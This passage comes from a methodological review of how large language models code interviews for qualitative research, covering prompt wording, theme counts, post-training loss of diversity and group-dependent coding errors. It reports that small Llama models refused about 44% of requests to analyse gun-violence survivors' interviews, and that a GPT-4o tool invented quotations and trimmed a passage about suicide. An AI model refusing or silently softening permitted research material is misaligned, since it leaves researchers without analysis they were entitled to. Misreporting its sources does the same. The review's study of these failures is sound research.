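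Higher temperature made immediate agreement less likely in all six models, and mixed personalities did so in four, but neither reliably improved the match with human coding. Discussion didn't help much either. Depending on the model, the final codes after discussion matched the human codes on 82% to 90% of decisions, compared with 86% to 90% for a single copy working alone. Of 432 detailed comparisons between discussion and a single copy, 70 showed a reliable difference, and the single copy did better in 65 of those.

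As with the students' comments on AI learning aids, most codes don't apply to most segments, which inflates agreement. A model that never applied any code would probably match the humans about 92% of the time, more often than any of the models did, so agreement would barely change if a personality led a model to miss a rare code. Boldness and empathy are also ways of arguing, not professional interests like those a doctor or a social worker brings. And the codebook was well tested, which leaves less for a role to influence than developing themes without a codebook does. Borchers and colleagues give good reason not to expect a personality to make deductive coding more accurate, but little evidence about whether a role changes themes.

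*Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026) varied the role given in the prompt for inductive coding. The researchers had small Llama models code interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence, in 118 runs with different settings. The share of model codes that matched a human code rose by 0.4% when the role changed from "a Black anthropologist" to "an African American studies anthropologist", but a small difference is expected because the two roles are nearly synonyms. The share of human codes that the models found rose by 1% when the study description named the men's race and gender. Splitting the transcripts into short question-and-answer chunks had a much larger effect, capturing 32% more of the human codes than whole interviews did. A single word also had a more obvious effect than the role in early tests. When the prompt requested "codes",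 the models often wrote about slang and coded language, so the team asked for "themes" instead.

Elaborate prompts don't necessarily produce better themes. In *Enhancing Thematic Analysis With Local Large Language Models*, Meyer, Baker and Keefe (2025) used a small Llama model to analyse comments from 44 software users under four prompt designs. Four professionals rated the themes from a plain request at 4.1 out of 5. A design that added a role, step-by-step reasoning and processing in batches scored 3.9. It also missed one of the research team's six themes, about a feature called Insights, which the plain request had found. With so few raters, the scores are effectively tied, and because the design changed several things at once, the role may not have contributed to the missing theme.

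An instruction can also set the attitude a model takes to the data. Khan, Kegalle and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Thematic Analysis*, had two researchers and two models apply 11 themes to 17 statements about Robodebt, an unlawful Australian scheme that used automated income matching to demand money from welfare recipients. The statements came from people the scheme had pursued and from Scott Morrison, a former prime minister defending his role in it. The models tended to take official statements at face value, and Llama 2 hardly ever assigned "Denial of Personal Responsibility". The team then added "Be sceptical" and "Be parsimonious" to the prompt and switched to newer models, some of which assigned that theme about as often as the humans had. Because the models changed along with the prompt, this difference can't be attributed to the two instructions alone.

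Khan and colleagues noticed that if researchers adjust a prompt until the model agrees with them, the agreement is no longer much evidence that the researchers were right. They considered whether they had been too eager to see the theme of denial, and decided they hadn't. For the theme of repayment, they concluded that the models were right to assign it more often, and that human coders may overlook themes that seem boring.

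### The number of themes

A prompt that asks for five themes fixes the number regardless of how varied the interviews are. If the interviews contain nine patterns, the model has to merge some into broader themes, and those that few people mention will probably disappear first. If they contain only three, the model has to pad the list to reach five.

Direct tests of this are hard to find, but two of the studies above contain hints. In Zhu and colleagues' best runs, the first long lists of codes covered all 11 of the final human codes. Coverage dropped noticeably after a clustering program cut the lists to roughly the number of codes the human coders had started with. In the diabetes study, some codes, such as remote work, were irrelevant at some clinics. The search program returned loosely related passages anyway, and GPT-4o built points from them where a researcher would have noted nothing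 to report. The request for three to five points per question probably encouraged this.

### Paired prompts, contrary cases and a log

The most useful check is to change one part of the prompt at a time and rerun it on the same transcripts with the same model. Keeping the model fixed matters because, in *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder*, different models given expert roles varied considerably in the themes they chose.

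| Part of the prompt | What to run alongside it | Sign that it narrowed the output |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | A broader question, or its opposite (benefits instead of barriers) | The same passage supports opposite codes, or a theme vanishes |
| Examples | The same question without them | Most points resemble the examples, and the second run finds others |
| Role | No role, or one with different interests | Themes follow the concerns of the assigned profession |
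| Number of themes | Half as many, then twice as many | Distinct codes merge, or themes appear with only one weak quotation |
| Study's aims | Only what is needed to understand the transcripts | Codes use the study's vocabulary where no participant did, or the wording favours the hoped-for result |

Models also vary from run to run with an identical prompt, so one run of each version isn't enough. *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) ran each model six times on a therapist's interview and kept the themes that appeared in at least half the runs. Repeated runs can also be used to compare prompts. Suppose *reliance on others* appears in five of six runs with the barriers prompt and one of six with the neutral prompt. If the wording made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 8% of the time, so this result is suggestive and worth a few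 more runs. A split of six to none would occur about 0.2% of the time. An analyst who compares twenty themes should expect one or two to look suggestive by chance. A real difference shows only that the wording matters. To decide which version is closer to what the patient meant, the analyst has to go back to the transcript.

The second step is to ask for contrary cases. For each theme, the analyst can tell the model to quote passages that don't fit it, or to answer "none". The prompt should ask for passages, which the analyst can check, rather than a verdict. With Balani and Panda's brutally critical prompt, 29 of 30 responses cast doubt on a real effect, and asking the model why a theme is wrong could discredit a sound theme in the same way.

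Khan and colleagues made a set of 58 cards, the AI Sub Zero Bias cards, to help researchers question their prompts and the results. Structure cards cover the wording and organisation of the prompt, Consequences cards cover the implications of the results, and Output cards are for recasting the results in unusual formats to help the researcher see them afresh. Nickels (2024) reports in *Research finds Large Language Models are biased* that the group first met at a hackathon in 2023. The cards are a sensible way to start a debate within a research team, but their makers left testing whether they improve an analysis to future work.

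The last part of the procedure is to keep a log, starting before the first run. *Not a Collaborator or a Supervisor, but an Assistant* (2025) suggests that analysis software could require researchers to enter their hypotheses and research questions in advance, to counter confirmation bias. Each later entry should record the full prompt, the model and its settings, the date, the output and the reason for the next change. The log should also include rejected versions. Martinez Montes and colleagues used version 8 of their coding prompt to produce the codes for their evaluators. Such revision is normal, but if someone tries eight prompts and keeps only the one with the most appealing themes, readers can't see that choice. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, the opposing agents' results were almost the same in the first round and diverged over the next nine, and the choice of which result to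 report widened the gap further.

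## Generating themes: the categories models default to and what they leave out

Even a neutrally worded prompt leaves some interpretation to the model. If the health service simply asks for the themes in its forty interviews, the model could place the daughter who sets up the video call under *family support* or *loss of privacy*. Nothing in the prompt favours either theme, so the choice depends on the model's training. Several parts of training could produce a default interpretation, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

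### How training could produce a default

Models are trained on plenty of English text about patients and technology, but on little text in Luganda or Runyankore by women who have lived with a childbirth injury. Much of the English text comes from reports and articles that already sort people's troubles into "barriers" and "support". This imbalance very likely affects the themes a model generates, but the link is an inference. Demonstrating it would require training two models on different text and giving both the same interviews.

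Prediction could also pull coding towards the most probable reading. Suppose that writers in the training text describe situations like the daughter's as support 70% of the time and as lost privacy 30% of the time. A model that learned those shares perfectly and sampled its answers from them would code about 28 of forty such passages as support and 12 as lost privacy. But if the researcher sets the temperature to zero, so that the model always gives its most probable answer, it would code all forty as support. The same would happen to the more common reading in any uneven split. Researchers often choose such settings to make their results repeatable, and may lose the less common reading as a result.

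Developers then tune the model on people's preferences, which can turn a small preference into a large one. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) sets out the standard formula, in which tuning multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × r) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here r is the answer's reward, a score learned from people's preferences, and β is how strongly tuning favors answers with higher rewards. If support starts at 60% and lost privacy at 40%, and support's reward is just 0.1 higher, tuning raises support to 80% with β at 10 and to 97% with β at 30. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) likewise concludes that when raters disagree, the tuned model vastly over-represents the majority's preference.

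Preference tuning explained only part of the loss of variety in one real model. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from each stage of training. They collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Two fully tuned versions kept 34% and 38% of the untuned model's variety. Training the models to imitate example answers caused the larger losses, removing 62% and 38% of the original variety, and preference tuning removed a further 4% and 23%. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reward-based training kept 93%.

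Varied wording can hide a loss of variety in meaning. On story-writing, one tuned model's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A long list of differently worded codes may therefore contain only a few ideas. However, none of the 15 tasks tested was interview analysis, and on tasks with right answers, some of the lost variety was among wrong answers.

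Researchers understand fairly well why tuning might favour tidy accounts. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, summarise research in which annotators preferred answers that the untuned model was already likely to give, even when the alternatives were equally correct. The evidence that tuning favours positive accounts is weaker. The positivity bias in the diabetes-care study is consistent with that idea, but nobody has traced the bias to tuning.

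Dierking and colleagues tested whether a default can also weaken a model's understanding of the alternative. They trained three models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. The models soon favoured the trained side in most answers, even about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of the training. With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side on request, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view. Only a small share of the failures were outright refusals. Further training on recognition questions alone restored much of the ability. The experiment shows that the effect can happen, but not how large it is in commercial models, whose developers combine many training objectives.

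In safety tuning, the last stage that matters here, developers train models to refuse some requests for violent or sexual material and to handle others cautiously. Refusals are easy to demonstrate because they appear in the output. When a model softens material instead, the output doesn't show that it has done so, and an analyst who finds a mild account of a violent event can usually only guess at the reason.

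### Is the flattening built in?

Boudourides (2026) makes the strongest claim, arguing in *LLMs for qualitative and mixed-methods social network analysis* that models structurally favour majority interpretations because they predict the most probable continuation of a text, and that better models will have the same tendency. Boudourides calls the result semantic homogenisation, in which different meanings collapse into one uniform category. In the article's example, members of a marginalised community understand a relationship as "protective solidarity", but the model records it as "friendship" or "support".

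The article offers no data for this, and it also warns readers not to treat statements about what models can do as permanent. The reasoning also has a gap, because a model that predicts well has to learn the 30% reading as well as the 70% one. Something else, such as a temperature of zero or a round of tuning, has to turn 70% into 100%, and people can change both.

Skobelev and colleagues prove a version of this point. They measure sameness as the probability that two answers to the same prompt match. They show that the gap between this probability for a model and for people can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones. So as a model's predictions approach the real distribution of answers, its answers must become about as varied as people's. They then compared four small models with people's answers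 to three large social surveys. At first, three of the four models typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After training on enough real answers, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than people, which is hard to reconcile with a built-in tendency to favour majority answers.

The Olmo results also count against the structural argument, since the version trained only to predict text had far more variety than the fully tuned ones. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) counts against it too. It re-examines a well-known claim that models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Much of the similarity came from answering the same prompt. Some remained after a fairer comparison, and changing the prompt reliably increased variety.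 Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

A weaker version of the claim may well be true, that commercial models flatten unusual meanings when given ordinary prompts. The fix that Skobelev and colleagues tested needs many human answers, which nobody has for forty new interviews. It would count against even this weaker version if newer models covered the uncommon readings in a set of interviews as well as a second human team does, or if asking for conflicting readings closed the gap. Boudourides would look right if the gap stayed the same size across several generations of models with different tuning.

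### Lives that training text covers thinly

Pechilis, Getahun and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Depth in AI-Generated and Human-Synthesized Thematic Analyses*, studied 17 Ugandan women recovering from surgery for obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury that causes incontinence. An experienced researcher interviewed them in local languages, and the analysis used English translations. Six researchers, four based in the United States and two in Uganda, developed the human codebook. The human analysis was complete before anyone ran the AI analysis with Versa, a University of California tool based on GPT-4o.

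The human team had 54 codes and Versa had 39, of which 35 matched, so Versa covered 65% of the human codes. The 19 missing codes can't all be attributed to the model's defaults, because the human team took some of its codes from the interview guide and from theories of behaviour, and a model can't easily reconstruct those from transcripts.

The themes differed more than the codes. Versa produced "physical symptoms" and "emotional impact", which anyone could have written from the research question alone. The human themes included "wearing a diaper or padding" and "self-hatred". When Versa received the human codebook, it still produced "emotional distress", though it added "coping mechanisms". The women often mentioned "digging", meaning farm work, and carrying a jerrycan. Versa's analysis kept the idea of physical activity but left out both details. The omission matters little in a list of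 topics, but anyone writing advice on recovery would want to know which physical tasks the women did.

In Versa's first analysis, half of the excerpts about living with fistula were not real quotations. One excerpt in the second analysis was real but incomplete. A woman recalled people telling her that she would never heal and was meant to die, and Versa left out her next sentence, in which she asked herself why she didn't kill herself. Safety tuning could explain the omission, but so could a general tendency to choose short excerpts, and the excerpt did keep "You are meant to die". Versa also built its final analysis by condensing 17 separate ones, which could have removed detail on any subject.

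Refusals are much clearer in the interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. Zhu and colleagues found that their small Llama models refused 44% of requests on average, even though the prompts described the work as an analysis of survivors' experiences. The refusals most often cited the description of violence. The models almost always refused passages in which the men used a racial slur, though the men did not use it as an insult. They also often refused passages about sex and race, both central to the original study. The models left up to 65% of what some men said unanalysed.

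The codes the models did produce were hard to use. Each run returned an average of 3,072 different codes, only about 10% of which resembled any human code. Grouping them by computer cut the best runs to 57 and 45 codes, but then only 4 of the 11 final human codes still had a match. In its worst run, the smallest model focused too heavily on the men's use of words such as "get" and "like" in African American English, and after grouping, none of its codes matched a human one. Another run produced "Gang affiliation codes: Blood gangs" from passages mainly about injuries and fights, which suggests that the model filled a gap with a stereotype.

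The refusal rate was almost unrelated to how many human codes a run captured, probably because the 11 codes were common enough to appear in passages the models didn't refuse. Anything the men said only in the refused passages would have been lost, and the capture score wouldn't show it. The models had one billion and eight billion parameters and were chosen because a university could run them on its own servers. Current commercial models are far more capable, so this refusal rate may not apply to them.

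In the third case, a model left a political idea out of a summary. Mulcahy and Whittingdale (2026), in *Can AI understand feminist discourse?*, used ChatGPT Edu to draft 17 summaries of interviews with activists in the Rape Crisis movement of England and Wales. It was good at facts such as birthplaces, schools and parents' jobs. But when an activist explained why Women of Colour need specialist services, it wrote that context is "everything" and referred to "the social crossroads where harm is produced". Mulcahy and Whittingdale's own version names racism, misogyny, patriarchy and capitalism, and uses "intersectionality", the term for how such forms of oppression combine. That word or "intersectional" came up 47 times in the interview.

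The model kept the crossroads metaphor but dropped the concept it stands for, which is a loss for an archive whose users will search by keyword. This is only one example, however, and the 47 mentions come from the whole interview, while the disputed sentence summarises a section of about 500 words. Mulcahy and Whittingdale attribute the omission to the amount of misogynistic and pornographic material online. They didn't test this, and a general tendency to replace technical terms with plainer ones would explain the sentence equally well.

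### Where models kept up with people

Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, ran a more controlled comparison on one two-hour focus group, in which seven people with long-term health conditions discussed a proposed AI tool for encouraging physical activity. A panel of three researchers agreed on 14 inductive codes. Two other researchers and three AI systems (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT, a ChatGPT-based tool) then analysed the transcript without seeing the panel's work or each other's. The panel scored each analysis from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the panel's codes.

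The human analysts averaged 3.64 and 4.07, and the models' averages fell within the same range (4.07 for GPT-5, 3.93 for QualiGPT and 3.64 for Claude). People and models also agreed with the panel equally well when using a fixed codebook (a kappa of 0.34 for both). Fabrication was rare. Of 168 excerpts the models cited as evidence in the inductive analysis, two did not support their code. Another 14 were the facilitators' words, which the models had been told not to code.

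The human analysts and the models approached the data differently, which the averages don't show. On the lack of personal care, the human analysts wrote codes such as "patients as individuals", while the models described a fault in the system's design. One participant asked of the proposed tool, "For fluctuating conditions, can it change like that?" The models turned this into a need for flexible, adaptive programmes and scored 5 out of 5 on that theme, where both human analysts scored 3. The models also brought AI into passages that had little to do with it. Someone designing the tool might prefer the models' approach, but it would leave out some of what a researcher studying the experience of illness needs.

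Hill and colleagues suggest that the models did well partly because AI in healthcare is a familiar topic in policy writing. Models may do well on familiar public topics in general. In *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Tools With Human Coding*, a study of Australian news results and tweets about COVID-19, 13 of 20 model themes fully matched human themes and the other seven partly matched.

Martinez Montes and colleagues had four experts judge 24 extracts from 15 interviews about software engineers' well-being, and the experts chose the model's codes in 58 of 95 decisions (61%). This preference is less decisive than it sounds because one expert, who chose the model's codes 20 times out of 23, accounts for most of the lead. The other three chose them 38 times out of 72 (53%).

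The researchers think polish may explain part of the preference. Model codes were concise and consistent, while human codes were often longer and sometimes repetitive. When the experts later graded another 24 sets of model codes from 1 to 4, the explanations accompanying the codes scored highest (3.21) and the balance between surface and latent meaning scored lowest (2.59). Some experts noted that a persuasive explanation could make a weak code look better. The prompt had also told the models to check their codes against the description of "excellent" work in the experts' grading scheme, so the grades probably overstate the codes' quality. If experienced researchers tend to prefer polished wording, the people who rate answers during training probably do too, and tuning on their ratings could lead models to produce tidy codes.

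### Fewer and larger themes

Several of these studies suggest that grouping codes into themes loses more than coding itself does. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (Jeldtoft and Yousef, 2026) provides the clearest figures. The study used Danish interviews about family life from the 1950s to the 1970s. A small open model, Mistral 7B, coded each segment separately and explained every code. It then built a first set of themes from 12 random codes and went through the rest one at a time, either assigning each to an existing theme or setting it aside. Whenever the codes set aside reached 20, the model could add themes.

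In five segments coded by both the model and three human coders, the model used four different codes, while the humans used eight or nine. Two experts who didn't know which codes were the model's still rated how well the codes captured those segments at 3.40 out of 5 for the model and 3.13 for the humans. The gap widened at the next stage, across the five complete interviews kept for testing.

| Themes from 291 interview segments | Human analyst | Model |
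|---|---|---|
| Number of themes | 19 | 10 |
| Average codes per theme | 20.8 | 46.7 |
| Codes in the largest theme | 54 | 148 |
| Largest theme's share of all assigned codes | 14% | 32% |

A large theme can include codes that count against it. One of the model's themes, "Impact of Feminist Movements", was about a profound effect on people's lives, but one of its 125 codes was for *not* taking part in the feminist activism of the 1980s.

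Jeldtoft and Yousef suspect that their own procedure contributed. Assigning a code to an existing theme is easier than creating a new one, so the first 12 codes may have shaped everything that followed. Model size could also matter. Another study using Mistral 7B, included in Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues' review, found that the model produced keyword-like codes and missed irony. But themes also matched human analysis less well than codes did with other models and procedures. Versa's codes resembled the human ones more than its themes did, and Zhu and colleagues' best runs lost most of their matches when codes were grouped. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), a study of research on human–robot interaction, likewise found lower similarity for themes and subthemes, with the clearest differences in those involving lived experience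 and social meaning.

### What studies of this size can show

One documented case, such as a model cutting a quotation just before a woman mentions suicide, is enough to show that this kind of loss can happen. Small samples can't show how often it happens, and each comparison has its own weakness.

| Study | Material | Model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pechilis and colleagues | 17 interviews | GPT-4o | The judges knew which analysis was the model's |
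| Zhu and colleagues | 21 interviews | Llama, 1 and 8 billion parameters | A program matched the codes, and people reviewed only a sample of matches |
| Mulcahy and Whittingdale | 17 summaries, one shown as an example | ChatGPT Edu | The authors picked the example and wrote the rival summary |
| Hill and colleagues | One focus group | GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, QualiGPT | A single transcript on a topic familiar to models |
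| Martinez Montes and colleagues | 24 extracts from 15 interviews | Several 2025 models, including o3-mini | Short extracts reward polished wording |
| Jeldtoft and Yousef | Five interviews | Mistral 7B | Only one person made the human themes |

The more serious problem is that the weaker models got the harder material. GPT-4o and two small Llama models analyzed material from Ugandan patients and gunshot survivors, while GPT-5 analyzed a discussion of AI in healthcare. The parity in the focus group could therefore come from a better model or an easier topic. Separating the two would require giving a current model interviews from a community that training text covers thinly, and comparing its analysis with those of at least two independent human teams. The second team matters because people also differ. For example, Hill and colleagues' two human analysts scored 5 and 3 on the fragmentation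 of care.

These studies also cannot show why a theme is bland. The training text, the tuning, the prompt or the method of condensing could each be a cause. Running the same transcripts through the untuned and tuned versions of an open model such as Olmo would at least isolate the effect of tuning.

The same caution applies to what the models found and the people didn't. Versa produced four codes that the human team lacked, including *multiple surgeries*, which the team had left out because the women often didn't specify which operation they meant. Zhu and colleagues listed 14 new model codes and judged that the interviews supported three of them: Black men's mental health, racial profiling and police bias, and self-awareness and personal growth. In *Analyzing Nurse Sentiment in a Dutch Regional Newspaper During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out a prominent theme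 of nurses as heroes, which the human researcher had omitted on purpose, though a reader of the study might still want to know it was there. With flexibility in the focus group, the models seem simply to have picked out something that one of the two human analysts hadn't identified as a separate point. A fair comparison has to count such cases, or every difference will look like a failure by the model.

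### How to expose a default

The first step is to read some transcripts before running the model, picked at random because the most vivid or earliest interviews may be unusual. Boudourides similarly recommends studying a few cases in depth, then running the model on the larger collection, then returning to the key cases. A larger sample is less likely to miss an uncommon pattern. If four of the health service's forty patients hold back from the doctor, a random sample of ten transcripts will miss all four about 30% of the time, and a sample of twenty about 5% of the time.

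The analyst should then list the themes the sample suggested and, separately, the themes someone would guess from the topic alone. The model can help with the second list if the analyst asks it for likely themes before supplying any transcripts. "Barriers to digital access" would almost certainly be on that list. A guessable theme may still be true, but it needs good supporting passages, because the model could have produced it without the transcripts. If a theme from the sample is missing from the model's results, the analyst already knows which transcripts to check.

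The last step is to look for passages that no theme covers. This requires a record linking every theme to its codes and every code to its passage, which Jeldtoft and Yousef's workflow keeps automatically. The workflow also keeps a pool of codes that fitted no theme, which the analyst should read along with any passages that received no code and any that the model refused. The analyst should count refusals separately, since a script that skips them could silently drop nearly half the material. The analyst should also check the largest theme carefully, because codes that contradict its description can go unnoticed there.

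Researchers can also count words. Listing the words that participants used often but that never appear in the model's themes would have turned up "jerrycan" and "intersectionality" within minutes.

Boudourides also suggests asking the model for conflicting interpretations. Dierking and colleagues' experiments are a reason to test that request before relying on it, since a model may fail to recognise a reading that its training discouraged. The health service could give the model the passage about the daughter and ask whether the patient is holding anything back. If the model says no even though the patient practically says so, its answer of "none" for the other 39 transcripts is very weak evidence that those patients held nothing back.

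## Applying a codebook: errors that differ between groups of speakers

Applying a finished codebook means deciding whether each code fits each answer. A fixed list of codes leaves a model less room to substitute its own categories, but the model may still apply the codes more accurately to some people's words than to others'. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives this as an example of systematic error, which, unlike random error, doesn't average out in a large sample. Ashwin and colleagues' study of Rohingya refugees tested for such differences using real interviews and a record of who the speakers were.

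### Parents in Cox's Bazar

Interviewers in Cox's Bazar, a district of Bangladesh with large refugee camps, asked 2,407 parents what they hoped for their eldest child. Some of the parents were Rohingya refugees and others were local Bangladeshis. An average interview had about 13 questions, with answers of about 14 words. A household survey recorded the parents' age, schooling, income, refugee status and experience of trauma.

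Trained sociologists read some of the transcripts closely and developed a codebook, and the study uses 19 of its codes. The codebook distinguishes ambition (a concrete goal, such as becoming a doctor) from aspiration (a value, such as living with dignity). Aspirations are either religious or secular. Other codes describe what parents could do to help, such as *low budget* or *reliance on God*. The sociologists then coded 789 interviews, marking whether each code was present in each answer.

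Ashwin and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, and to two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one tuned for chat. Their prompts were careful by the standards of 2023. Each prompt covered one code and one question with its answer, defined the code, and gave four worked examples, each with a short interpretation before the label. The prompt for religious aspirations, for instance, listed wishes such as the child becoming a Hafiz (someone who has memorised the Quran), with an instruction to ignore religious activities the child had already taken up.

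The study compared the models with iQual, a method that some of the same researchers developed earlier. For each code, iQual turns every answer into numbers, for example by counting its words, and trains a small classifier to predict the sociologists' decisions. It tries several kinds of classifier and keeps the one that predicts best on answers left out of training. The large models had only a definition and four examples, whereas the small classifiers learned from hundreds of coded interviews.

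### A regression test for differential error

The test checks whether the speakers' characteristics predict the model's errors. The analyst first subtracts the human code from the model's code for each interview. If the sociologists found religious aspirations in two of ten answers and the model found them in three, the error is +0.1.

A regression of these errors on the speakers' characteristics then estimates how the error changes with each characteristic when the others stay the same. An F-test compares how well the characteristics together predict the error with how well they would by chance. If the p-value is below 0.05, chance alone would produce an association this strong less than 5% of the time.

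Among the health service's 100 older and 100 younger patients, the invented model that missed more older patients reported 16 too few cases in the older group and 3 too few in the younger group. Its average errors were therefore −0.16 and −0.03, and the test measures the difference between them, −0.13. This difference equals the model's change to the gap between the groups, from +0.10 to −0.03. With 100 patients in each group, a difference that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 500 studies. The test would miss the problem more often than not if each group had only 25 patients.

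A code can also fail the test when the model's error rates are the same for everyone. The invented model with equal error rates had average errors of −0.02 for older patients and +0.01 for younger ones, because the code applied to more of the older patients and so there were more chances to miss it. A large enough study would detect that difference, but it would not be evidence that the model is worse at coding what older patients say.

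### What the models got wrong

Ashwin and colleagues ran the test on 667 interviews, using 12 characteristics. The last column gives the number of codes with a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about one such code.

| Method | Average F1 score | Decisions matching the sociologists | Codes failing the test, of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iQual | 0.542 | 96.9% | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 0.414 | 90.9% | 10 |
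| Llama 2 | 0.290 | 85.4% | 8 |
| Llama 2, chat version | 0.274 | 85.1% | 8 |

iQual also made many mistakes, with an F1 score of only 0.542, but they depended much less on who was speaking. Adding ChatGPT's paraphrases of the interviews to iQual's training material barely changed the average F1 score (0.541) but raised the number of failed codes to three.

All three language models applied most of the codes more often than the sociologists did. Secular aspirations appeared about 1.2 times as often as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about 3 times as often in ChatGPT's, which would badly mislead anyone studying how much religion matters to these parents. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it included "achieving professional success" under secular aspirations, while the sociologists coded career goals as ambition. A model that followed the prompt would therefore still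 have over-coded secular aspirations.

The differences between groups also changed. In the sociologists' codes, refugees expressed low educational ambitions for their children significantly more often than their hosts did. With ChatGPT's codes, the refugee coefficient changed sign and was no longer significant. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that such reversals can happen when errors are related to the characteristics under study. ChatGPT's codes also suggested that parents had low educational ambitions for sons more often than for daughters. The sociologists' codes showed no evidence of this, and iQual's codes for the larger sample weakly suggested the opposite.

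The detailed regressions link ChatGPT's errors to parents' schooling on five codes. The signs in those tables fit errors calculated as human code minus model code, rather than model code minus human code. If so, ChatGPT over-assigned *no ambition*, *low ability* and *low awareness* most to parents with little schooling, and *secular aspirations* and *high educational ambition* most to parents with a lot of schooling. For *no ambition*, the excess shrank by about 6 percentage points for every ten additional years of schooling. This pattern looks very much like a stereotype of educated and uneducated parents, although differences in how the two groups talk could also produce it.

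These characteristics explained little of the variation in ChatGPT's error, at most 12% on any code. But real differences between groups can also be small. On the code for low educational ambition, a difference in error of about 1.6 percentage points between refugees and hosts reversed the apparent finding.

### Why models over-code rare codes

Suppose a model finds 80% of the answers where a code applies and wrongly adds the code to 5% of the others. Here are the results for 1,000 answers when the code is rare and when it is common.

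| | Rare code | Common code |
|---|---|---|
| Answers where the code applies | 20 | 300 |
| Correctly coded (80%) | 16 | 240 |
| Wrongly coded (5% of the rest) | 49 | 35 |
| Total the model reports | 65 | 275 |
| F1 score | 0.38 | 0.83 |

The model has the same error rates for both codes, yet it reports the rare one more than three times as often as it occurs and slightly under-reports the common one. This happens because the model can wrongly add the rare code to 980 answers but can miss it in only 20. With these error rates, a model will over-report any code that applies to fewer than 20% of answers. The share of correct decisions does not reveal this, since it is about 95% for the rare code and 90% for the common one.

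Small differences in error rates between groups matter most for rare codes. Suppose 2% of answers from both refugees and hosts express a code, but the model wrongly adds it to 5% of the remaining refugee answers and 3% of the remaining host answers. It will then report about 65 cases per thousand among refugees and 45 among hosts, even though the code is equally common in both groups.

A language model also has no information about how rare a code is unless the prompt mentions it. In the prompts for codes such as religious aspirations and vocational training, the code applied in two of the four worked examples. Taken as typical, those examples would imply that the code applies to half the answers. iQual's classifiers learned the real frequencies from the sociologists' coding, which probably explains much of their advantage.

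### Reasons for caution about the Rohingya results

The models are now old. The journal version, published online in 2025 and in print in August 2026, lists Llama 3 among its keywords, and its abstract states the same main conclusion about bias, but its advice is milder. In 2023 Ashwin and colleagues wrote that training a small model on human codes was "probably preferable", and in the journal they write that it "may be preferable".

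The models worked from machine translations into English. Some interviews were in Bengali and others in Rohingya, and the Rohingya ones were transcribed in Bengali before being translated into English. Refugees' words therefore probably passed through an extra language more often than their hosts' words. This could make a model's errors differ between the groups even if it treated the English text of both in the same way. The models also saw each answer without the rest of the interview, and fourteen words give little basis for deciding whether a parent's hope is a value or a goal.

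Codes like these are hard for any model. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) cites research in which the clarity, concreteness and objectivity of a code predicted GPT-4's performance better than the size of the codebook did. "Aspiration" is not concrete, and *high awareness* required the model to infer how well a parent understood how to reach a goal. The Rohingya results are therefore weak evidence of how a model would apply a codebook of topics such as cost and waiting times.

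The comparison with iQual is also less one-sided than it appears in the table. The researchers held back 200 interviews from iQual's training but tested for bias on 667, so iQual had presumably learned from most of the interviews in the test. The results are closer for refugee status alone than for all 12 characteristics together. Refugee status was related to ChatGPT's errors on four codes and to iQual's on three, though ChatGPT's differences were mostly larger. One of the 12 characteristics, the survey round, doesn't describe the speaker. It was the only one clearly related to ChatGPT's errors on *high ability*, so ChatGPT's failure on that code is weak evidence of bias against any group.

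More fundamentally, the test assumes that the sociologists' coding is correct. If they had coded hosts more accurately than refugees, a model that coded both groups equally well would fail the test. iQual would pass, because its classifiers learn to reproduce the sociologists' decisions, including their mistakes.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a partial remedy in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*. They give the model's instructions to two more people who had no part in the reference coding, and use their errors to estimate how much of the model's error comes from ambiguity in the task. The method is for rating scales. If the new coders are one level off on 10% of items and the model on 20%, the formula attributes 10 / (10 + 20), or a third, of the model's errors of that size to the task. This is a rough rule, since it would attribute half of the errors to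 the model even if the model erred exactly as often as people. But running the human check separately on refugees' and hosts' answers would show whether one group's answers are harder for everyone to code.

### Newer models

Overall accuracy has improved a great deal. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, April 2026) tested 46 model configurations on 150 transcripts in which refugees describe what they still need in a camp. Each configuration picked the main need from nine categories. Two experienced coders set the reference, and a third researcher settled their disagreements. Agreement was measured with alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Thirty-two configurations reached at least 0.80, the usual threshold for reliable coding. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.92 and chose the same need as the reference in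 93% of cases. When it disagreed, it had usually picked another need the speaker had presented as important.

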